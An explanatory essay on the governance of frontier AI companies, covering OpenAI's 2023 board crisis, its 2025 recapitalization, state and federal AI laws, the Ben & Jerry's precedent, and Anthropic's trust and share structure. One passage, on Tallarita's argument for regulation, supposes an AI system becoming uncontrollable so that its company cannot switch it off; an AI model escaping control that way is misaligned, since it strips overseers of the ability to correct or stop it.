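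A company could raise cash through special kinds of debt and use it, instead of equity, to pay staff and suppliers. A company that issues a "corporate social responsibility bond" does not have to repay the loan if it meets its social goals. FLY paper is a cheap loan that turns into equity if the founders abandon the mission. Existing owners would then hold a smaller share, so they would lose money by pushing the company away from its mission. The main problem with both is finding enough lenders. Startups cannot borrow from the general public and would need rich individuals or institutions willing to accept poor returns for the sake of the mission. OpenAI had already looked for generous backers when it was purely a charity and had not found nearly enough.

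A more hopeful article in Lawfare argues that supporters of self-regulation should learn from the failure of OpenAI's board and give internal safety bodies the kind of protection that independent government agencies have, including protection against removal. This could help a safety committee that a chief executive wants to disband, but it would not have saved OpenAI's directors in 2023. Investors already had no power to remove them, and they gave way because the staff were about to leave.

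### Would regulators do better?

Even if AI companies cannot govern themselves, governments may not be able to govern them either, but Tallarita thought they must try because of the risk of catastrophe. Contracts cannot cover every eventuality, so corporate law gives someone the right to decide when something unforeseen happens. The owner of a factory that turns out to be dangerous, for example, can shut it down. Tallarita asked what use that right would be if an AI system became uncontrollable and the company could not switch it off. He called for "extraordinary legal controls" like those governments apply to nuclear proliferation and biological hazards. He thought good corporate governance could help in the meantime but could not replace such controls in the long term.

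On its own, this argument supports regulation only if governments act before anyone builds a system that nobody can switch off, since a government could not switch it off either. Critics doubt that governments have the foresight to do this. An essay in City Journal argues that legislation moves slowly, political coalitions break up and technical definitions go out of date, so regulators swing between doing too little and too much. The essay recommends that industries regulate themselves, because they can move faster.

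The US government gave these critics a new example in 2026. President Trump signed an executive order that set up a nominally voluntary testing programme for frontier models, the most advanced AI systems. According to Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, the programme quickly became compulsory licensing in practice. The administration revoked public access to Anthropic's model Fable because of security fears, and OpenAI appeared to be limiting its GPT 5.6 model to a small set of US companies at the government's request. Nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. If this account is right, the government could stop a release without any published standard for when to do so.

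The political theorist Hélène Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas argue in *We need to democratize AI* that citizens' assemblies should hold AI companies to account. They say the OpenAI crisis exposed the weakness of corporations, and they consider governments too slow and bureaucratic. An assembly would be harder for the industry to capture than a permanent agency, but it would still need a government or a court to enforce its decisions.

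The best reply to the sceptics is that a law can bind every company at once. OpenAI's directors lost because their staff could move to Microsoft, where the charity's rules did not apply. If a law requires every developer of frontier models to pass a safety test, researchers cannot escape it by changing employers, and investors cannot escape it by backing a less cautious competitor. This addresses Tallarita's worries about both hiring and capital within one country, but companies and researchers could still move abroad. Gatti thinks a multilateral approach would ideally work best, because AI's impact is global.

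Regulators, however, would also have trouble getting reliable information about the company, as the old board did. McCauley testified that the directors could not trust what their chief executive told them, and a government agency is even further from the company's daily work. An agency has to know what a company is doing to restrain it, so the modest measures that Toner and McCauley suggested, transparency and incident tracking, may matter more than they seem to.

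OpenAI now asks for regulation itself. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, writes that frontier laboratories today "largely set their own rules" for managing the most serious risks, and that Congress should replace this with mandatory national requirements. OpenAI wants the requirements to cover only the handful of well-resourced companies with the most capable systems, which would spare the small firms that Toner and McCauley worried about. But Toner and McCauley also wanted policymakers to act independently of leading AI companies, and OpenAI is offering Congress its own blueprint for the law. Its support is good evidence that voluntary restraint now has few defenders even among the leading companies, but weaker evidence that the rules it prefers would be strict enough.

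### Binding rules in late 2026

When Gatti reviewed Tallarita's article in June 2024, the European Union's AI Act was the only stringent regulation he could cite. Since then, three US states have passed laws on frontier AI. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes legislation in California, New York and Illinois that covers transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. OpenAI says it supported California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

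These subjects are close to what Toner and McCauley asked for. Rules on them affect a company's internal governance mainly through what it has to write down, publish and report. An incident-reporting rule does not determine who sits on a board, whom the directors answer to or whether they can fire the chief executive, so the events of November 2023 could happen again at a company that complied with it.

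Congress was considering a stronger measure. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted to give AI companies a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harm, and to let the government block unsafe models. The proposal would also override state AI laws. A duty of care would not change how directors are chosen, but it could give them more influence, because a director who wanted to delay a release could argue that going ahead would expose the company to legal liability. This is close to Tallarita's idea of making safety profitable.

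OpenAI is also bound by terms that other companies are not. According to Not For Private Gain, its 2025 recapitalization requires the directors of its new public benefit corporation to put the charitable mission ahead of shareholders' interests in decisions about safety and security.

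## Can control by a mission-bound board be made to work?

OpenAI accepted this rule because it needed approval from the attorneys general of California and Delaware to restructure. That suggests one way to repair control by a mission-bound board is to back the board with officials who have legal power. The opposite view is that a board able to override investors endangers both the company and the board's own mission, and that stronger legal backing increases the danger.

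### The case for stronger legal backing

Nonprofit law scholars Ellen Aprill, Rose Chan Loui and Jill Horwitz start from the duty of a charity's directors to make its subsidiaries serve its purposes, however much those subsidiaries are worth. In *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* they argue that if the directors who fired Altman doubted they could still supervise him, they "were acting responsibly", even though the company nearly collapsed. But the scholars also think the most careful structure is useless if directors neglect their duty to the charity's purposes, and they wanted some government authority to stay alert.

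In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan that would have left the charity with a large stake in the business but no control over it, partly because the Japanese investor SoftBank had made new funding conditional on removing the profit caps. The Not For Private Gain campaign wrote to both attorneys general in 2025, urging them to keep the charity in charge. In May 2025, after talks with the two offices and with civic leaders, OpenAI agreed to keep the charity in control. People outside those talks cannot tell how much the letters influenced that decision.

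This was a better result than Aprill and her colleagues had expected from regulators. But the attorneys general had unusual leverage because OpenAI needed something from them. If the charity's board neglects the mission in future, the attorneys general will have to take action on their own initiative.

Fan and Nguyen studied OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's company xAI, and concluded that the companies' custom-made structures were full of conflicts. They propose instead to amend corporate law so that every AI startup must have a safety committee on its board. OpenAI already has one, on terms that the attorneys general set.

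### OpenAI since October 2025

In the recapitalization of 28 October 2025, OpenAI named its new public benefit corporation OpenAI Group PBC and the charity above it the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation received 26% of the shares, plus a right to more if the company reaches a set valuation. Microsoft held 27%, and other investors and current and former staff held the remaining 47%.

The Foundation's control does not depend on the size of its stake. It alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove any of them. It can also veto changes to the company's public purpose and certain major transactions. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, set out the main conditions that the attorneys general attached:

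- The Foundation keeps its power over the company's directors, and the attorneys general expect it to use that power for the mission.
- Most of the company's directors must be independent of management.
- On safety and security, directors "must solely consider the Mission".
- The Foundation must keep its Safety and Security Committee, whose chair may not sit on the company's board.

The committee can require changes to safety procedures and stop the release of a model, even one that passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The chief executive or someone he designates ordinarily decides whether to release a model, on the advice of an internal group, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The committee therefore has to learn enough, early enough, to overrule that decision. The old board had trouble getting the information it needed in time, and a veto does not by itself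 give the committee better information.

The two boards also overlap heavily. At the time of the recapitalization, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, sat on the company's board. The eighth, Zico Kolter, chairs the safety committee. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust, joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 and is a non-voting observer on the company's board. Aprill told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the mission better than OpenAI's earlier proposals, but said of directors on both boards that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

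Another objection is that the directors' duties have changed. Before October 2025, the people running OpenAI owed their duty only to the charity's purpose. As directors of a public benefit corporation, they must now balance that purpose against shareholders' returns and the interests of others the company affects. In theory, this makes them answerable to investors and less free to put the mission first.

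Fried and Reiter reply that the new duties barely constrain anyone. The safety clause removes profit from the decisions that matter most to the mission, and the attorneys general define safety and security issues to include everything the safety committee decides. On other questions, Delaware law does not specify how much weight each interest should get, so directors could give profit 20% of the weight and divide the rest between the mission and everyone else affected. A court would uphold any decision that a person of sound judgment could approve, as long as the directors were informed and had no personal interest in it. Directors without a conflict of interest would not have to pay damages even if they lost the case.

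This is a good answer to the fear that investors will force directors to favour profit. It does not help if the directors themselves want to favour profit, because the law gives them just as much freedom to do that, except on safety and security. The public cannot sue them over it. The attorneys general could press the Foundation to replace them, but Fried and Reiter doubt that they would have the will, the means or the political influence.

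### The ice cream precedent

Most critics fear that mission-bound directors will do too little, but Fried and Reiter think such directors may also do too much. The two use the term "guardians" for people who choose their own successors, answer to nobody and can override investors for the sake of a mission. They know of only three companies that combined such guardians with investors whose interests sharply conflicted with the mission: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

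When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to leave the brand's social mission to a board controlled by independent directors, while Unilever ran operations and finance. The two sides settled their disputes in private for about two decades. Then, in July 2021, the board decided over Unilever's objections to announce that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel.

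Several American states sold their Unilever securities, an activist investor intervened, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company the permanent right to keep selling the ice cream. Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble" because the directors hurt investors and also achieved the opposite of their aim.

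In 2025 Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate company. That company imposed a nine-year term limit that disqualified the chair and two other independent directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign a new code of conduct. Several former directors are challenging the changes in court. Fried is not a complete outsider, because he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes the paper covers.

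Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI. The directors nearly wiped out the investors' stakes, Altman stayed, and several researchers the press described as safety-minded later left to start competing companies. During the crisis, one director reportedly told executives that destroying the company "could be consistent with the board's mission". Fried and Reiter doubt that directors who answered to people with money at stake would have let the crisis go so far.

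The comparison has weaknesses. Fried and Reiter infer that safety worries were at least part of the reason for firing Altman, which is hard to reconcile with WilmerHale's findings. They answer that the damage was the same whatever the motive. But if the directors were trying to restore honest reporting to the board, the departure of some researchers is weak evidence that they defeated their own purpose.

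The Ben & Jerry's case can also support the opposite conclusion. The directors failed because Unilever still controlled the business and could hand the Israeli rights to someone else. A reformer could reasonably argue that the directors, like OpenAI's board in 2023, had the power to start a fight but not enough to win it.

Fried and Reiter are more persuasive on the European foundations that control profitable companies, which others have cited as a hopeful precedent. The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk and needs its profits to pay for medical research. The trust that controls the American chocolate maker Hershey needs its profits to run a school. Their missions give them a reason to want what investors want. OpenAI's mission may require the company to give up a profitable product, so the success of these foundations is weak evidence that its board could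 make it do so.

Fried and Reiter do not know whether society would be better off without OpenAI's guardians, though their examples might suggest a broader conclusion. They advise investors to be wary of guardians whom nobody can remove, predict that few companies will choose to have them, and warn regulators not to rely on companies adopting them voluntarily. Like Tallarita, they think a few cautious companies would achieve little among less cautious competitors. This is a good argument for a compulsory rule like Fan and Nguyen's.

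### Anthropic's trust and the power to undo it

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation too, but decided this was not enough. Its paper *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the legal form allows directors to weigh the public interest but does not make them directly accountable for it. In 2023 Anthropic therefore created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors.

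A supermajority of stockholders could amend the trust without the trustees' consent, a power Fried and Reiter call a "kill switch". Stockholders could presumably use it to remove the trustees and the directors the trustees had chosen. The trust's legal advisers described the power as "a kind of failsafe" in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). They said the required majority would grow over time but did not publish the figure.

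Fried and Reiter think investors would rarely have to use the switch, because the threat of it would keep the trust's directors from provoking them. They also doubt that investors would use it to stop directors from averting a real catastrophe. But they accept that the switch makes the trust more likely to do too little. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* was more critical, arguing that Anthropic had never publicly shown that the trust could do anything its stockholders disliked.

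Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, under a structure that divides control between the trust and the seven co-founders. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust elects and removes a majority of the directors (four of seven). A company owned by the co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other three directors.

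The voting power of Anthropic's seven founders far exceeds their financial stake. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares and that a block of 846.8 million shares is about 5% of the company, which implies that the founders together own roughly a tenth of it. Their special share lapses if fewer than three of them remain in the founders' company for 90 days, whereas the trust's share has no expiry date.

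Anthropic picked the first trustees. Since then, the serving trustees have chosen their successors for one-year terms, in consultation with the company. In late October four of the five seats were filled: by Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the group looks like a body for good governance, not for AI safety. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

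*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) reports that the trust can stop company decisions, but it would apparently have to do so through its directors.

It is harder to establish who can now amend the trust. For *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the LessWrong writer loops (2026) read the company's certificate of incorporation shortly before the flotation and found no clause that let shareholders override the trust. Any such power must therefore be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. Mowshowitz reads the later S-1 filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Employees hold a special class of shares that carries votes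 only on certain matters.

If the 2023 rule survives and counts votes in the ordinary way, outside investors can no longer use the kill switch without the founders, because it requires a supermajority and they hold at most 49.9% of the votes. This is an inference, since the current terms may count votes differently. In May 2026, Fried and Reiter expected the opposite, that a flotation would dilute the founders and make the switch easier for other investors to use.

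### One dismissal under three structures

In 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed a chief executive whom staff and investors supported. No overseers have tried this under either of the newer structures, so several of the answers below about what would happen if they did are inferences from the published rules.

| | OpenAI in 2023 | OpenAI now | Anthropic now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can reverse it? | The directors | The company's directors, or the Foundation by replacing them | The directors; the trust, by replacing its four; perhaps founders and employees together (inference) |
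| Who can sue? | Directors and two attorneys general | The attorneys general; large shareholders, with poor prospects (inference) | Shareholders, with poor prospects (inference) |
| Who supplies computing power? | Microsoft | Microsoft and others | Several companies, including Amazon and Google |
| Who can leave? | Nearly all the staff, to Microsoft | Staff, to any rival (inference) | Staff, to any rival (inference) |

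OpenAI's investors have gained a small formal power since 2023. Holders of two-thirds of the votes outside the Foundation can remove up to a third of the company's directors in any 12-month period. Based on the stakes announced in October 2025, and assuming one vote per share, shareholders other than the Foundation held 74% of the votes, so removing directors would take just over 49%. Without Microsoft, these shareholders held only 47%, so they would need its support. Even if they removed directors, the Foundation could fill the empty seats with people who agreed with the dismissal.

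The overlap between OpenAI's boards would probably help a dismissal of the chief executive last, because the Foundation is unlikely to overrule the company's directors when most of its own directors are the same people. But the overlap also lets a chief executive who wins over a few directors protect himself on both boards, and Altman sits on both.

At Anthropic, the trustees could not dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, themselves and would have to rely on the directors they choose. In early October, according to loops, one of the four board seats the trust fills was vacant, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders, including Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president. If they had split evenly on dismissing him, the motion would presumably have failed. The trust would have had to fill its fourth seat first, and a new director's arrival at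 that moment might have revealed the plan.

If the dismissal went through, Amodei's supporters could have a legal way to challenge it that Altman's lacked. Amodei is one of the seven founders who control the special share, and Mowshowitz's reading implies that the founders could overrule the trust if employees joined them. Anthropic's staff might only have to vote, whereas OpenAI's had to threaten to destroy the company. That would be less chaotic, but it would leave the trust weaker than OpenAI's old board against an alliance of the chief executive and staff, which is what defeated that board.

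Lawsuits would probably not decide whether a mission-bound board keeps control at OpenAI or Anthropic. While OpenAI is unlisted, a shareholder needs at least 2% of its shares to challenge how the directors balanced their duties. At a listed company such as Anthropic, a holding worth $2 million is enough under Delaware law. Courts would apply the same lenient test to either suit, although a board that acted as hastily as OpenAI's did in 2023 might struggle to show that its decision was informed. Under the 2023 terms, groups of stockholders who had held enough of Anthropic's equity for long enough could also enforce the trust. The trust is not a charity, so no attorney general is likely to supervise it as closely as the two who oversee OpenAI's Foundation.

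Any single supplier of computing power now has less leverage than Microsoft had in 2023. OpenAI also buys from companies such as Oracle and Amazon, and Amazon and Google hold Anthropic shares without votes. But the bills for computing are now very large. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) puts Anthropic's future leases for computing and infrastructure at $417 billion, while Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion. If a board's decision drove away customers or staff, the company would still owe its lease payments, so the board might come under heavy financial pressure even if every supplier stayed neutral.

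Neither new structure stops employees from leaving. Fried and Reiter expect OpenAI's current directors to hesitate to hold back a project, because its engineers could take the work to another company or start their own. Anthropic's stock market listing may make leaving easier, since employees who own listed shares can sell them without waiting for the company to arrange a sale. Fan and Nguyen propose a compulsory safety committee, but it is meant for AI startups, so employees could still leave for a company like Microsoft.
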